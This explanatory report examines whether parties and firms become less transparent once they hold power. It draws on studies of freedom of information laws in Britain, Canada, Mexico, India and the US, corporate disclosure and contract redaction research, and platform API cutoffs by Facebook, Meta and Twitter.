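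In March 2016 the commission reported that the Act was generally working well and that there was no evidence it needed to be restricted. *Open and transparent government*, Hancock's ministerial statement to Parliament, rejected new fees. It said the government would use its veto only after a ruling by the Information Commissioner, who hears appeals, and would not legislate on the veto "at this stage". Cameron's government had considered weakening the law, and Worthy attributes its eventual promise of restraint to both the commission's endorsement and the scale of resistance from the press and civil society. By then the Act had been in use for a decade, and the people who relied on it were ready to defend it.

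### A promise that left fewer traces

In the Canadian province of British Columbia, the New Democratic Party (NDP) consistently called for stronger access laws during its 16 years in opposition. When it took power in 2017, its leader, John Horgan, told the minister responsible in a published letter to improve the access rules and speed up replies. MacLeod (2020), in *NDP Government Backs Off Pledge to Cut Government Secrecy*, reports that Horgan's letter to her successor three years later contained neither instruction.

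Horgan said the work was continuing. He also complained that parties were filing requests for political advantage, and admitted he had benefited from the same tactic in opposition. A missing line in a letter is weak evidence by itself, because a government can drop a priority when the work is finished. But the province's main FOI advocacy group said the government had made no changes to the access law that improved access. British Columbia is also one of three provinces that have introduced legislation since 2024 giving public bodies more room to withhold, delay or dismiss requests, according to Walby and DeGroot (2026), in *Provincial laws make it harder to access government records*.

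### Disclosure laws as insurance

More than 80 countries have passed FOI laws, which is puzzling if power makes parties wary of openness. Berliner (2014), in *The political origins of transparency*, argues that politicians who are unsure of keeping office can benefit from passing an FOI law. If they lose the next election, they will want to know what their successors are doing, and their successors will find a law harder to withdraw than a custom or a promise. In India, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) has used FOI requests this way in states run by the Congress party, and Congress has done the same in a state run by the BJP.

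Some invented numbers show how the incentive works. Suppose an FOI law would cost a party 60 points over the next term if it stayed in office, because of embarrassing disclosures. If the party lost, the law would be worth 40 points to it as a way of watching the new government. With q as the chance of losing, the law's expected value to the party is:

40q − 60(1 − q) = 100q − 60

| Chance of losing office | Value of a full law | Value of a law half as strong |
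| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −50 | −25 |
| 20% | −40 | −20 |
| 40% | −20 | −10 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | +20 | +10 |

A party that cared about nothing else would pass the law only if its chance of losing the next election were above 60%. But suppose it had promised the law, and dropping the bill would do it 30 points of damage through accusations of betrayal. If its chance of losing were 20%, passing the full law would do 40 points of damage, so it would rather drop the bill. A law half as strong would do only 20, so the party passes that instead. Labour did something similar. This approach works only if critics punish a weak law less than a missing one. Delaying the law's start until after the next election reduces the damage further, because the party then has nothing to disclose under it during the current term.

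The argument also implies that an opposition party would lose interest in openness as it becomes confident of winning. Worthy gives an example from the 1930s, when Arthur Henderson, a senior Labour politician, opposed reforming Britain's main secrecy law because "we might want to use it when we are back in power".

### Testing the insurance argument

Berliner tested the argument on developing and post-communist countries from 1990 to 2008. The figures here come from an earlier version in Berliner's dissertation, *Institutionalizing Transparency* (2012). The data contain 2,033 observations, each covering one country in one year, and countries leave the data once they pass a law. The model estimates how the chance of passing a law in a given year depends on political competition, controlling for factors such as income, level of democracy, corruption and foreign aid.

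One of Berliner's two measures of competition counts changes of governing party over the previous five years. For an otherwise average country, the estimated chance of passing a law was 5% with no changes, 8% with one, 14% with two, 23% with three and 34% with four, though only one observation had four. A new government's early enthusiasm probably can't fully explain this pattern, because the second and third changes should then have added little.

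The other measure compares the largest opposition party's share of the vote with its average over the previous four years. When the share was steady, the chance of a law passing was again 5%. It rose to 11% when the share was 20 percentage points above the average, although only one observation in twenty showed a rise that large. Recent transitions to democracy, corruption and the number of international campaign groups with members in the country made no clear difference. Countries were more likely to pass a law if their neighbours had.

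A stronger opposition can also force a government to act, which would produce the same pattern even if the government did not want insurance. In South Korea, Kim Young-sam won the presidency in 1992 after a campaign in which the main candidates promised an FOI law. His party controlled parliament, but the bill made slow progress until the party lost its majority in April 1996. The law passed that December, and an opposition candidate won the next presidential election a year later. Berliner reads this as a party preparing for defeat, but the law could equally have passed because the party could no longer block a popular bill.

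This objection applies less to the count of changes in government, since frequent past turnover does not give today's opposition extra seats. Even so, the study explains when countries pass laws, which is not quite the same as whether parties keep promises. A government might pass a law it never promised, or one so weak that it keeps the promise in name only.

Berliner and Erlich (2015), in *Competing for transparency*, compared Mexico's 31 states and the Federal District, which each decided when to pass an access law. Comparing states within one country removes many of the differences in history and national institutions that complicate comparisons between countries. States with more political competition passed their laws sooner, even after the analysis accounted for the governing party, corruption and civil society.

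Mexican states also hold elections and inaugurate governors at different times, which helps to separate the possible motives. A party seeking votes should pass a law before an election, and a reforming newcomer should pass one after taking office. A party seeking insurance has reason to act whenever defeat looks likely, and even in the weeks between losing an election and handing over power. Berliner and Erlich found most support for the insurance motive.

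Competition seems to affect the strength of laws as well as their timing. OpenGlobalRights' *Open budgets, open politics?* reports that Mexican states with an entrenched dominant party were more likely to delay passing transparency laws, and that the laws they did pass tended to be far weaker. This fits the invented numbers for a party with little chance of losing. The party that had just lost the presidency after 71 years also backed a stronger draft of the federal law than the winner did, which hints at the same effect.

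*Twenty years of transparency research*, a review of work on fiscal openness, reports that political competition is associated with greater transparency but political polarisation with less. The insurance argument alone would predict more transparency under polarisation, because a party that fears its opponents should value insurance more. Perhaps polarisation also makes disclosure more damaging, because opponents make more use of every embarrassment.

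### Leaders who want to watch their allies

A weak governing party has a reason to accept openness as insurance. Michener (2015), in *How cabinet size and legislative control shape the strength of transparency laws*, identifies a reason for a leader in a strong position to want it too. Michener accepts that single-party governments usually resist strong laws when they control parliament, because secrets stay within the party and the leader has little to gain by exposing them. But when the cabinet includes many parties, the leader may know little about what allied ministers are doing and still take the blame for their scandals. A disclosure law lets journalists and the public help monitor those ministers.

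Michener's *The presence of more parties in a governing cabinet can encourage greater transparency* uses Brazil as its main example. Cabinets there have included more than seven parties. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva sent Congress a fairly weak freedom of information bill so that the defence and foreign ministries would accept it. His party then strengthened the bill in the lower house, but the chair of a Senate committee, supposedly an ally of the president, held it up. In the first year of Lula's successor, Dilma Rousseff, corruption allegations hit six ministries, only one of which her own party ran. Rousseff gathered enough support to defeat an attempt to weaken the bill, which became law in November 2011.

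Brazil's bill grew stronger on its way through Congress, while Labour's plan had shrunk before it reached Parliament. Labour's majority helped ministers limit the law, whereas Brazil's presidents needed theirs to overcome allies who did not want to be monitored.

Brazil is a single case, and Michener presents the work as developing a theory rather than fully testing it. Rousseff had other reasons to act. She had promised an FOI law when Brazil agreed to co-chair the Open Government Partnership, an international transparency initiative, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had ruled against Brazil in a case about access to the truth. Michener does not specify how many parties a cabinet needs before monitoring becomes worth more than secrecy.

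Michener's argument about single-party governments fits several of the other cases. Horgan's NDP promised better access in 2017, when it depended on the Green Party, and the instructions disappeared in 2020, just after it won its own majority. Cameron had governed in coalition before he won a Conservative majority, and he set up the FOI commission two months after that win. But the coalition had also considered restricting heavy users of the Act in 2012 and 2013. Two parties in a cabinet may be too few for Michener's effect to appear.

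### Changing a law after it has passed

Berliner wrote in 2012 that no country had ever revoked a freedom of information (FOI) law, but politicians can also restrict such a law without repealing it. In Britain, ministers or MPs have proposed restricting the Freedom of Information Act roughly every 18 months to two years since 2005. According to Worthy, only one attempt succeeded, an exemption for the monarch and the heir to the throne, which Labour pushed through with little publicity at the end of its time in office in 2010.

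Ontario went much further in 2026, when Doug Ford's government gave the premier, ministers and their political staff near-blanket exemptions from the province's FOI law. It then used the new rules to refuse a request concerning Ford's mobile phone, according to Global News' *Ontario applies new transparency law to Premier Doug Ford’s cellphone, denies access*. By June the changes were in force and other requesters were receiving refusals, CBC's *Ontario’s freedom of information changes are law* (2026) reports. An FOI law commits each new government to openness, even if its leader never campaigned on it, but a government that controls the legislature can rewrite the law.

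Canada's federal government, under Mark Carney, has also proposed limiting its access law to "official" records and excluding "ephemeral" ones, which could include emails, according to Bergeron (2026), in *Lawyers concerned by proposed changes to access to information system*. Caroline Maynard, the federal information commissioner, warned that the proposal could put "entire swaths of government-held records" out of public reach, as Bronskill (2026) reports in *Bid to narrow transparency law ‘a move in the wrong direction’*. People would keep the right to request records, but its usefulness would depend on how officials distinguished official records from ephemeral ones.

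Governments have narrowed and delayed FOI laws much more readily than they have repealed them. How often parties keep the original promise is less clear. Worthy follows one party in detail and Berliner records when laws passed, but neither counts the pledges that parties dropped.

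## Do officials in power withhold more once a disclosure law exists?

A government can release less under a disclosure law without changing the law, because officials decide how hard to search for a record, how broadly to read an exemption and how long to take. In 2017 an Atlanta television station asked for the water bills of properties owned by the mayor and his brother, and the mayor's press secretary told staff to be "as unhelpful as possible". Cases like this show that officials sometimes obstruct requests to protect a politician. Two groups of researchers have tried to measure how often this happens, using large collections of real requests.

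### Identical requests and different election dates

*Electoral Incentives and Government Transparency* (Fisman, Malatinszky and Yegen, 2025) starts from 99,396 requests filed since 2010 through MuckRock, a website that sends records requests to US agencies and tracks the replies. MuckRock's users often send the same request to many agencies at once. This let the researchers compare how agencies handled the same request when their mayor or governor faced an election within 180 days and when they did not.

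In August 2020, for example, one person sent the same request to a number of police departments, five of which gave a clear answer. Portland, Oregon, was 70 days from a mayoral election, and its police rejected the request after election day. None of the other four cities had an election in the following 180 days. New York and Pittsburgh rejected the request, Salt Lake City granted it late and Orlando granted it in time. One such group is weak evidence, since three of the four comparison cities also rejected the request or granted it late. The election test used 269 groups of requests, with 4,269 requests in total to city and state agencies.

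A request counted as a failure if the agency rejected it or had not resolved it by a deadline based on the election date. The researchers applied the same deadline to every agency in a group so that the definition of failure would be the same for agencies with no upcoming election.

Requests in a matched group have the same content, requester and timing. This rules out several innocent explanations, such as journalists asking harder questions before an election or some people writing better requests. Matching cannot remove every difference between the places that received the request, so Fisman and colleagues ran further checks. They found that agencies did not receive more requests before elections, and that the results held when they left out any one state, region or type of agency.

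On average, an approaching election made no clear difference. The estimated failure rate was 1.2 percentage points lower before elections, and the margin of error excludes a rise of more than about 4 points. The picture changed when the researchers took account of corruption, which they measured by the number of state and local officials convicted in federal corruption cases between 1976 and 2002, relative to population. In their main model, the change in the failure rate before an election is:

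change = −0.136 + 0.487 × corruption score

A state with a score of 0.10 would have a failure rate about 9 points lower before an election. At 0.28 the rate would not change, and at 0.50 it would be about 11 points higher. In a separate estimate, the rate rose by 11.1 points in the most corrupt quarter of states, which is roughly 30% of the overall failure rate of 36.78%. The other three quarters showed small falls that could easily be due to chance. Outright rejections accounted for most of the pattern, and delays for much less.

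The average effect was null, and most agencies did not become less forthcoming when a disclosure could make their boss lose the next election. This counts against the simplest account of power and secrecy, in which holding office is enough to make officials hide things. A conscientious official may even hurry to release records before people vote, and a refusal can itself become a campaign issue. The clerk who handles the request also may not support the mayor.

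The corruption result has several limitations. Police departments received 56% of the requests in the election test, and police records are unusually contentious. The main analysis also leaves out requests that officials answered by saying no relevant documents existed. These made up nearly 23% of all the state and local requests, and MuckRock suspects that such answers sometimes conceal obstruction. Counting them as rejections gave a similar but smaller effect. The combined result for rejection and delay weakened when the researchers used a shorter deadline. Only 96 of the elections were close, too few to show whether officials withhold more when their boss is more likely to lose.

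The corruption score is also ambiguous. A state with many convictions may have more to hide, but it may also have had more energetic federal prosecutors, or weak local courts and newspapers that let officials refuse requests safely. Still, states with above-average corruption rejected more requests at all times, 24% against 15% elsewhere. In the matched comparisons, the strictness of a state's disclosure law on paper was not clearly related to how often its agencies rejected requests.

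### How Mexican ministries answered friendly and unfriendly towns

Every agency in the American study had an incumbent in charge throughout. Mexico is useful for studying what happens when power changes hands, because one disclosure system has operated there under several governing parties.

Vicente Fox promised an access law during the 2000 campaign that ended 71 years of rule by the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI). Once in office, he proposed a weak draft. Pressure from campaigners, the press and the opposition led to a much stronger law in June 2002, with support from all the main parties. Many observers ranked it among the best in the world. The law, which took effect a year later, created an independent regulator, the Federal Institute for Access to Information (IFAI), which heard appeals and ran an online portal for filing requests.

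Berliner, Bagozzi and colleagues (2019), in *The Political Logic of Government Disclosure*, studied requests made to federal agencies through this portal from 2003 to 2015 to see whether people in areas that had voted for the president's party got better answers. Requesters had to give an address, and officials could often see it. The researchers analyzed 456,747 requests after leaving out Mexico City, where media and campaign groups file a large share of requests, along with some rarely used agencies and the months between the 2012 election and the end of that year.

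The researchers used a computer model to sort the requests into 20 topics. They then compared only requests sent to the same agency, on the same topic and in the same year, and controlled for each request's length and complexity and the size and poverty of the town it came from. They did not have pairs of identical requests, so their comparison is less closely matched than the American one, but it covers about a hundred times as many cases.

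Requests from opposition areas did worse on five of six measures. The exception was the share of replies saying the information was classified or confidential. The table compares a town where the governing party had won 25% of the vote with one where it had won 75%. The figures in points are approximate because they come from rounded estimates.

| Type of reply | Average rate | Extra risk in the opposition town | Relative increase | Relative increase at Pemex |
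| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Took more than 20 working days | 33.2% | 1.5 points | 4.9% | 19% |
| Took more than 40 working days | 10.0% | 1.1 points | 13.5% | 31.1% |
| Claimed the information did not exist | 5.6% | 0.9 points | 19.8% | 44.6% |
| Required collection or paid delivery | 4.2% | 0.6 points | 12.8% | 78.6% |

The bias was small for a typical request but much larger at Pemex, the state oil company. Berliner and colleagues chose Pemex as an illustration, so it may not be typical of sensitive agencies. A false claim that a record does not exist is probably the most worrying reply in the table, because in this system it was often a safer way to refuse than calling the record secret, which an official would have to justify.

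The bias appeared almost entirely in requests that could embarrass the government, such as those about budgets, contracts, policing or individual officials. For requests about pensions, permits or medical statistics, only one of the six measures showed a clear difference. This is evidence against the idea that ministries were rewarding their supporters with useful information, because they would then have favoured supporters on questions about benefits and jobs too.

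The PRI won back the presidency in 2012, which gave the researchers a second test. Towns that had supported Fox's National Action Party (PAN) were now on the opposition side, and PRI towns were on the government's. Replies shifted in the expected direction on four of the six measures. In a town where the governing party's vote share was 20 points higher after the change, the share of replies taking more than 20 working days would fall by about 3 points. This test compares each town with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between PAN and PRI towns, such as wealth or education. But it doesn't control separately for each year, so the results could partly reflect national trends.

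Interviews and surveys make this explanation more plausible. In a 2007 survey of 1,221 senior officials, 73% agreed that the government should give access to all the information it produces, but 53% thought they could justifiably withhold a record if they suspected someone would use it to attack their agency. The head of one ministry's requests office said of the minister, "we have to protect him". Most heads of these offices could be fired at will.

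Some of the change in Mexico had little to do with parties. Palmer-Rubin, Tapia Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *Accountability in Time*, examined nearly two million requests filed between 2003 and 2019 and scored how much expertise each one showed. In the early years, agencies answered less expert requests three days faster than more expert ones, but by 2019 they answered the less expert ones two days slower. Experienced users had learned to write requests that were harder to turn down, and officials increasingly gave those requests better treatment. Ordinary people could therefore get less from the system, relative to specialists, than they had before, without any politician deciding to restrict it.

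### How Mexico abolished its regulator

Governing parties strengthened Mexico's system before one of them dismantled it. A 2014 constitutional reform under a PRI president gave the regulator, later named INAI, full autonomy, and a new general law followed in 2015. Federal officials were treating PRI towns better in those years, so a government can strengthen the rules while its ministries apply them unevenly.

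The regulator was weaker by 2023, when it could not decide appeals for several months because the Senate had left seats on its board vacant. In February 2024 President Andrés Manuel López Obrador proposed a package of constitutional changes that included closing the regulator. He lacked the votes, and observers took the package as symbolic, according to *Cambio constitucional, órganos garantes y acceso a la…* (2025). In June his party, Morena, and its allies won two-thirds of the lower house and came within a few seats of two-thirds in the Senate.

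The reform became official on 20 December 2024, under his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum. The government published a new transparency law on 20 March 2025, and it took effect the next day (Salvatierra and Guevara, 2026, *El nuevo modelo de acceso a la información pública en México*). The lower house had approved the legislation by 331 votes to 126 (Maldonado, 2025, *Diputados aprobaron leyes de transparencia*).

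A new body called Transparencia para el Pueblo (Transparency for the People) took over appeals against the federal executive. It belongs to the Anti-Corruption Ministry, which is part of the executive. Internal auditors in Congress, the courts and other institutions now decide appeals about their own employers. Nationwide, more than 270 authorities are taking over from 33 specialised regulators.

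| Feature | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who hears appeals against federal ministries | An autonomous regulator | A body within a ministry |
| Who chooses its leadership | The Senate | The executive |
| How it decides | By a board, in public | By one person |
| Grounds for withholding | 13 | 17 |
| Information about corruption cases | Agencies could not withhold it | Agencies can withhold it until the corruption is proved |

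Some of the new grounds are vague. Officials can withhold information to protect "social peace" or, in certain pending cases, "the interest of the State", and Salvatierra and Guevara point out that no law defines either term. The old national security exemption required a genuine purpose and a demonstrable effect. The new version lacks that wording in the comparison that the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 published in *El rediseño y la judicialización del derecho de acceso a la información* (2026).

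People can still challenge a decision in court, and the law provides for specialised judges. But court cases are slower and more expensive than appeals to the old regulator, and judges do not correct mistakes in a citizen's complaint as the regulator did. The new law keeps the principle that all public information should be open unless there is a reason to withhold it, and it improves on the old law by lengthening the list of information that agencies must publish without being asked.

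The government defended the constitutional reform as a way to save money and simplify the state. In June 2026 the Anti-Corruption Ministry said that the new body operated on 52% of INAI's budget and had helped save a billion pesos over two years (Canchola, 2026, *Anticorrupción presume ahorros con nuevo organismo de transparencia*). INAI has also faced accusations of corruption. Its former president, Adrián Alcalá, rejects them and says that the government closed the institute for administrative reasons (Mendoza, 2026, *Adrián Alcalá Méndez rechaza acusaciones de corrupción en el INAI*). A cheaper appeals body could be a sensible reform, but saving money did not require putting it under the executive or adding grounds for secrecy.

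The early results look poor for requesters. A journalists' group says that only 2.4% of appeals now succeed (Sustaita, 2026, *Tribunal obliga a LitioMx a transparentar información que clasificó como reservada*), but that figure is hard to interpret without INAI's success rate for similar cases. Vanguardia's *Sin INAI, el Congreso batea a los ciudadanos* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the internal auditors in Congress had considered well over a hundred appeals and decided none in a citizen's favour.

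The courts can still force a release, but few members of the public would spend months on a case. The state lithium company, LitioMx, had classified information about its exploration projects until 2031, citing national security. A news outlet in Sonora won its case after four months and received 401 pages, which showed that the company had reported no direct spending on exploration, extraction or production in 2025.

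Morena's election victory gave it the power to close the regulator, but López Obrador already wanted to do so when he lacked the votes. Time inconsistency is a poor explanation because his aims did not change after he won. The original promise also came from Fox, not from López Obrador's party. The case shows more clearly what a large majority can do to a commitment it inherits. Under the insurance argument, a party that expects to stay in office also has little reason to preserve a law that would help it in opposition.

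### India's information commissions

India's governments have kept the country's disclosure law but weakened the protection around it. Parliament passed a Freedom of Information Act in 2002, under a coalition led by the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), but the government never brought it into force. A coalition led by the Congress party took office in May 2004 and then pledged in its shared programme to strengthen the right to information. Parliament passed the Right to Information Act in 2005. Under the Act, officials must normally reply to requests within 30 days and can be fined personally if they don't. Independent information commissions hear appeals.

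The government that passed the Act soon tried to limit it. In 2006 the cabinet approved a change that would have kept many officials' written comments on files secret, then dropped it after protests. In 2013, after the central commission ruled that the Act covered the main national parties, the same coalition introduced a bill to exempt them, but it never became law. These attempts fit learning in office at least as well as time inconsistency, because the party had kept its promise and then experienced the consequences.

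The BJP returned to power in 2014. In 2019 its government amended the Act to let the central government set the commissioners' pay and length of service, which the Act itself had previously fixed. The standard term fell from five years to three. A 2023 data protection law widened the exemption for personal information by removing its public-interest test, and the change took effect in November 2025. Officials can still release such information under a separate public-interest provision, but requesters have lost an argument they could use when asking about a named official's conduct.

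India's changes were less drastic than Mexico's, but in both countries the government gained influence over the people who decide appeals against its refusals to release information. That influence may matter more than an extra exemption, because research on development projects suggests that access policies improve results only when people can appeal. Indian commissions have also had seats unfilled for long periods, which leaves people waiting for decisions on appeals that nobody has formally rejected.

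### Refusals, backlogs and the US federal record

People often say the US federal government has become steadily less open. Since the early 2010s, the share of Freedom of Information Act requests that agencies grant in full has fallen under presidents of both parties. Yearly requests rose from about 700,000 in fiscal year 2013 to about 930,000 in 2022, while the backlog grew from roughly 95,000 to more than 200,000. In 2023, agencies received over 1.1 million requests.

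A backlog can grow even if officials have not become more secretive. An agency that receives 1,000 requests a year but has enough staff to answer only 950 will have 200 overdue requests after four years, even if it never refuses anybody. The share of full releases may also fall because people are asking for different records. A request for a file full of other people's personal details, for example, will often produce a partial release no matter who is president.

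Rejection rates for requests sent through MuckRock varied widely by type of agency. Federal agencies rejected about 30% of the requests that got a clear answer, compared with 21% for state agencies and 15% for cities. Among federal agencies, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Agency rejected well over 60%, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation, which received the most requests, rejected nearly 35%. If people sent more of their requests to intelligence agencies, the federal rejection rate would rise even if no official became less willing to disclose.

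Mexico's records help distinguish a shortage of staff from a wish to withhold, because Berliner and colleagues measured how many requests each agency had received in the previous 30 days. They estimate that when that number doubled, the share of replies taking more than 20 working days rose by about 2 percentage points, slightly more than the difference between the friendly and unfriendly towns. The increase in requests did not lead to more claims that information was classified. Requests that used the vocabulary of newspaper stories about corruption got both slower replies and more claims of secrecy.

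An overstretched office will therefore tend to answer both harmless and embarrassing requests late, while an office with something to hide will tend to delay mainly the embarrassing ones. This distinction is useful but imperfect, since busy agencies in Mexico were also slightly more likely to say that information did not exist, perhaps because tired staff stop searching sooner.

A government can also create a staff shortage through its own decisions. In April 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services laid off the staff who handled records requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If a requester then waited a year because too few staff remained, the delay would have resulted from a political decision. The delay would be the same whether the aim was to save money or to avoid scrutiny, so judging the motive would require knowing whether the department cut other offices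 as deeply and whether it replaced the staff once the backlog became obvious.

### Power and something to hide

Neither of the two main studies follows the same people from opposition into government. The American study looks at officials already in power who face a greater risk of losing it, and suggests that, on average, this risk alone does not make them withhold more. The Mexican study comes closer to isolating the effect of holding power. When the presidency changed hands in 2012, the towns that got better answers also changed, although the law and most of the agencies stayed the same.

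Power seems to have mattered mainly when a disclosure might embarrass someone. Mexican officials treated politically friendly and unfriendly towns much the same when people asked about pensions, and American agencies became less open before elections only where past convictions suggested there was more to find. A plausible reading is that gaining power changes whom officials want to protect, while the contents of the records determine whether officials withhold them. The evidence that contents matter is weaker because researchers could not see the withheld documents.

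If this reading is right, overall disclosure rates can hide most of the damage. For example, an agency that refuses 10% of 90 routine requests and 40% of 10 requests for potentially embarrassing records has an overall refusal rate of 13%. If a new leader raises the refusal rate for the potentially embarrassing records to 60% and changes nothing else, the overall rate rises only to 15%, but the public gets a third fewer of those records.

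## Do companies become less open when they lead their markets?

Companies tend to disclose less to investors in industries dominated by a few large firms, which fits the idea that a market lead makes a firm secretive. But companies also tend to disclose less when new competitors arrive. The histories of individual firms are just as mixed. Facebook cut off a rival while it led its market, but Twitter restricted access without ever leading. Elastic and Redis, which make widely used software, adopted more restrictive licences and later returned to open ones.

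### Disclosure in concentrated industries

Ali, Klasa and Yeung (2014), in *Industry concentration and corporate disclosure policy*, measured the concentration of US industries using Census figures that cover private and listed companies. In more concentrated industries, managers issued earnings forecasts less often and over shorter horizons. Analysts rated the companies' disclosure lower, and the analysts' own forecasts suggested that they had less information. When these companies raised money, they preferred to sell shares privately to a few investors, which requires little public disclosure, rather than on the open market.

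All the measures point in the same direction, but they compare whole industries. The smallest firm in a concentrated industry gets the same score as the largest, and the comparison doesn't follow any firm as it gains a lead.

Concentration is also a poor guide to how much competition a firm faces. Researchers often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. Ten firms with 10% each give an index of 10 × 10² = 1,000. If foreign rivals drive out eight of them and the two survivors split the remaining domestic production equally, an index that counts only domestic firms rises to 2 × 50² = 5,000. A higher index is usually read as less competition, but the survivors face more than before. *Product market competition shocks, firm performance and CEO turnover* describes this problem in US data.

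Lang and Sul (2014), in *Linking industry concentration to proprietary costs and disclosure*, raised two further objections to this kind of research, using Ali and colleagues' findings as their example. First, theory does not firmly predict whether concentration should raise or lower disclosure. Second, it is hard to know which disclosures would help a rival. An earnings forecast published shortly before the actual results probably helps competitors very little. If firms in concentrated industries publish fewer of these forecasts, it may be because their managers face less pressure and would rather avoid questions from shareholders.

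### What happens when competition increases

Two studies found that firms disclosed less when tariff cuts exposed them to more competition, the opposite of what we would expect if a market lead made firms secretive. Huang, Jennings and Yu (2017), in *Product Market Competition and Managerial Disclosure of Earnings Forecasts*, studied large cuts in US import tariffs that exposed some domestic firms to foreign rivals but not others. The exposed firms issued fewer forecasts of their annual earnings. Ryou, Tsang and Wang, in *Product Market Competition and Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility Disclosures*, found that social responsibility reports also became rarer and shorter after tariff cuts.

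Other shocks had the opposite effect. When US states opened their banking markets to one another, for example, banks put more information into press releases. Li (2010), in *The impacts of product market competition on the quantity and quality*, found that firms disclosed more when they faced potential entrants and less when they faced existing rivals, which may explain part of the disagreement. A firm may publish bad news to discourage new entrants, but it gains little from informing existing rivals. Both effects of competition were weaker for industry leaders.

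Firms may even disclose information in order to cooperate with rivals. *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism* (Bourveau, She and Žaldokas, 2020) found that US firms put more detail into their financial reports after governments began to pursue cartels more aggressively. Firms that can no longer fix prices in private may use public documents to signal their plans, in which case more openness would be bad for customers.

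A change in trade secrets law gives cleaner evidence, because it changed how much firms lost by disclosing information without changing their market position. Since the 1970s, some US state courts have let employers stop departing staff from joining a competitor if the staff would inevitably use the employer's trade secrets there. *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure* (Li, Lin and Zhang, 2018) found that firms in those states then revealed less about their customers' identities. Once staff could no longer take a customer list to a rival, a firm gave away more by publishing it. The effect was stronger in industries where newcomers posed a greater threat.

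### What companies black out of their contracts

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to publish their important contracts but lets them redact details that would help competitors. These redactions are useful to researchers because they show that a company withheld information, whereas a company that discloses nothing may have had nothing to disclose.

Tian and Yu (2018), in *Redact When Competitors Act*, started from 12,394 SEC orders on redaction requests from May 2008 to December 2016. Their main sample has 2,536 observations with redactions and 14,960 without, each covering one company in one year. They measured competition by comparing the wording of companies' product descriptions. One measure captures how much rivals are changing their products in a company's markets, and the other captures how closely new rivals' products resemble the company's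 own.

| Increase of one standard deviation in | Chance of redacting before | Chance of redacting after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in rivals' products | 12.8% | 20.6% |
| Similarity of new rivals' products | 10.7% | 12.6% |

Threats from new rivals affected redaction only when those rivals had more cash or less debt than the company itself. Tian and Yu call the threatened companies incumbents, meaning any firm already selling in a market, whether or not it leads. The companies that redacted were on average smaller, younger and less profitable than those that didn't. One earlier study found more redaction in concentrated industries, and another found less.

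Many companies are secretive before they lead their markets. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, 2016) covers 2,199 companies that went public between 1996 and 2011. About 40% redacted at least one contract. Those companies tended to be younger, spend more on research and work in more competitive industries than the rest.

Secrecy cost these companies money because they sold their shares at a larger discount when they went public. Their shares rose about seven percentage points more on the first day of trading than those of other newly listed companies. The average rise was 21%. Over the next three years, they were more profitable than their industry peers and their sales grew faster. Some market leaders may therefore have been secretive from the start.

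When companies ask the SEC to let them redact information, they almost always cite fear of rivals, and the SEC seldom refuses. Tian and Yu found only ten refusals. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* reports that companies whose shares investors were betting against tended to perform badly after asking to redact, which suggests that some were hiding bad news. Weaker oversight also seems to encourage redaction. In *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, Thompson, Urcan and Yoon found that companies redacted more often after a 2019 change, unrelated to market leadership, reduced the SEC's supervision.

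Together, these studies support the proprietary cost explanation better than the idea that market leadership makes firms less open. But none of them tracks whether firms kept a promise to be open, so for that we have to look at companies that invited others to rely on their openness.

### Cutting off developers and researchers

An application programming interface (API) lets outside programs request data from a service. Other companies can use a platform's API to build products on the platform, and researchers can use it to study what people post there.

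Facebook opened its platform to outside developers in May 2007, when MySpace was the larger social network. With one person's permission, an app could also collect information about that person's friends. Facebook overtook MySpace in the United States in 2009 and passed a billion users in 2012. In January 2013 Twitter launched a video app called Vine, and Facebook cut off Vine's access to friend lists the same day, with the approval of Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In April 2014 Facebook announced that apps in general would lose access to friends' data, and gave existing apps a year to adapt.

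Facebook said it made the 2014 change because people were surprised to find friends sharing their information. The privacy problem was real, since an app had used this access to gather data on up to 87 million people for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. But privacy doesn't explain why Facebook singled out Vine on its launch day. Internal emails that a British parliamentary committee published in December 2018 show executives discussing what Facebook should get from developers in return for data. The committee's chairman said some companies, including Airbnb and Netflix, kept their access after others lost it.

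Facebook restricted its APIs again in April 2018, a few weeks after newspapers exposed what Cambridge Analytica had done. This time the scandal explains the timing well. Facebook had led its market for years, and its lead did not change that spring.

CrowdTangle tracked which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook was already dominant when it bought the tool in 2016 and made it free for many journalists and researchers. In 2020 a New York Times reporter began using it to publish daily lists of the links that drew the most reactions on Facebook, and right-wing commentators often filled them. Executives argued that the lists were misleading because reactions do not show how many people saw a post. Facebook broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021. The parent company, by then renamed Meta, stopped accepting new users in January 2022 and closed the tool on 14 August 2024,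 less than three months before a US presidential election.

Meta said, correctly, that CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, held more data, including the view counts that the company had complained were missing from the lists. But researchers had to apply through an outside institution, and most news organisations could not get access. Access may have improved for academics with time to apply, but reporters lost a tool for checking rumours quickly. Meta closed CrowdTangle eight years after buying it and several years after TikTok had become a serious rival, so embarrassment is a better explanation for the closure than a growing market lead.

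Twitter's record is harder to connect with dominance, because Facebook was always far larger. In its early years Twitter encouraged outsiders to build apps for reading and writing posts. In March 2011 it told them to stop building apps that competed with its own, and in August 2012 it limited most new apps to 100,000 users. People who had built a following on Twitter could not easily take it elsewhere, so Twitter may have had enough power over developers to impose these limits without leading the wider market. It was also about to sell shares to the public, and needed people to see its advertisements in its own app.

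Twitter later became much more open to researchers. In January 2021 it gave approved academics free access to its full archive of public posts, up to 10 million a month. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and announced in February 2023 that free API access would end. Large-scale access then started at about $42,000 a month.

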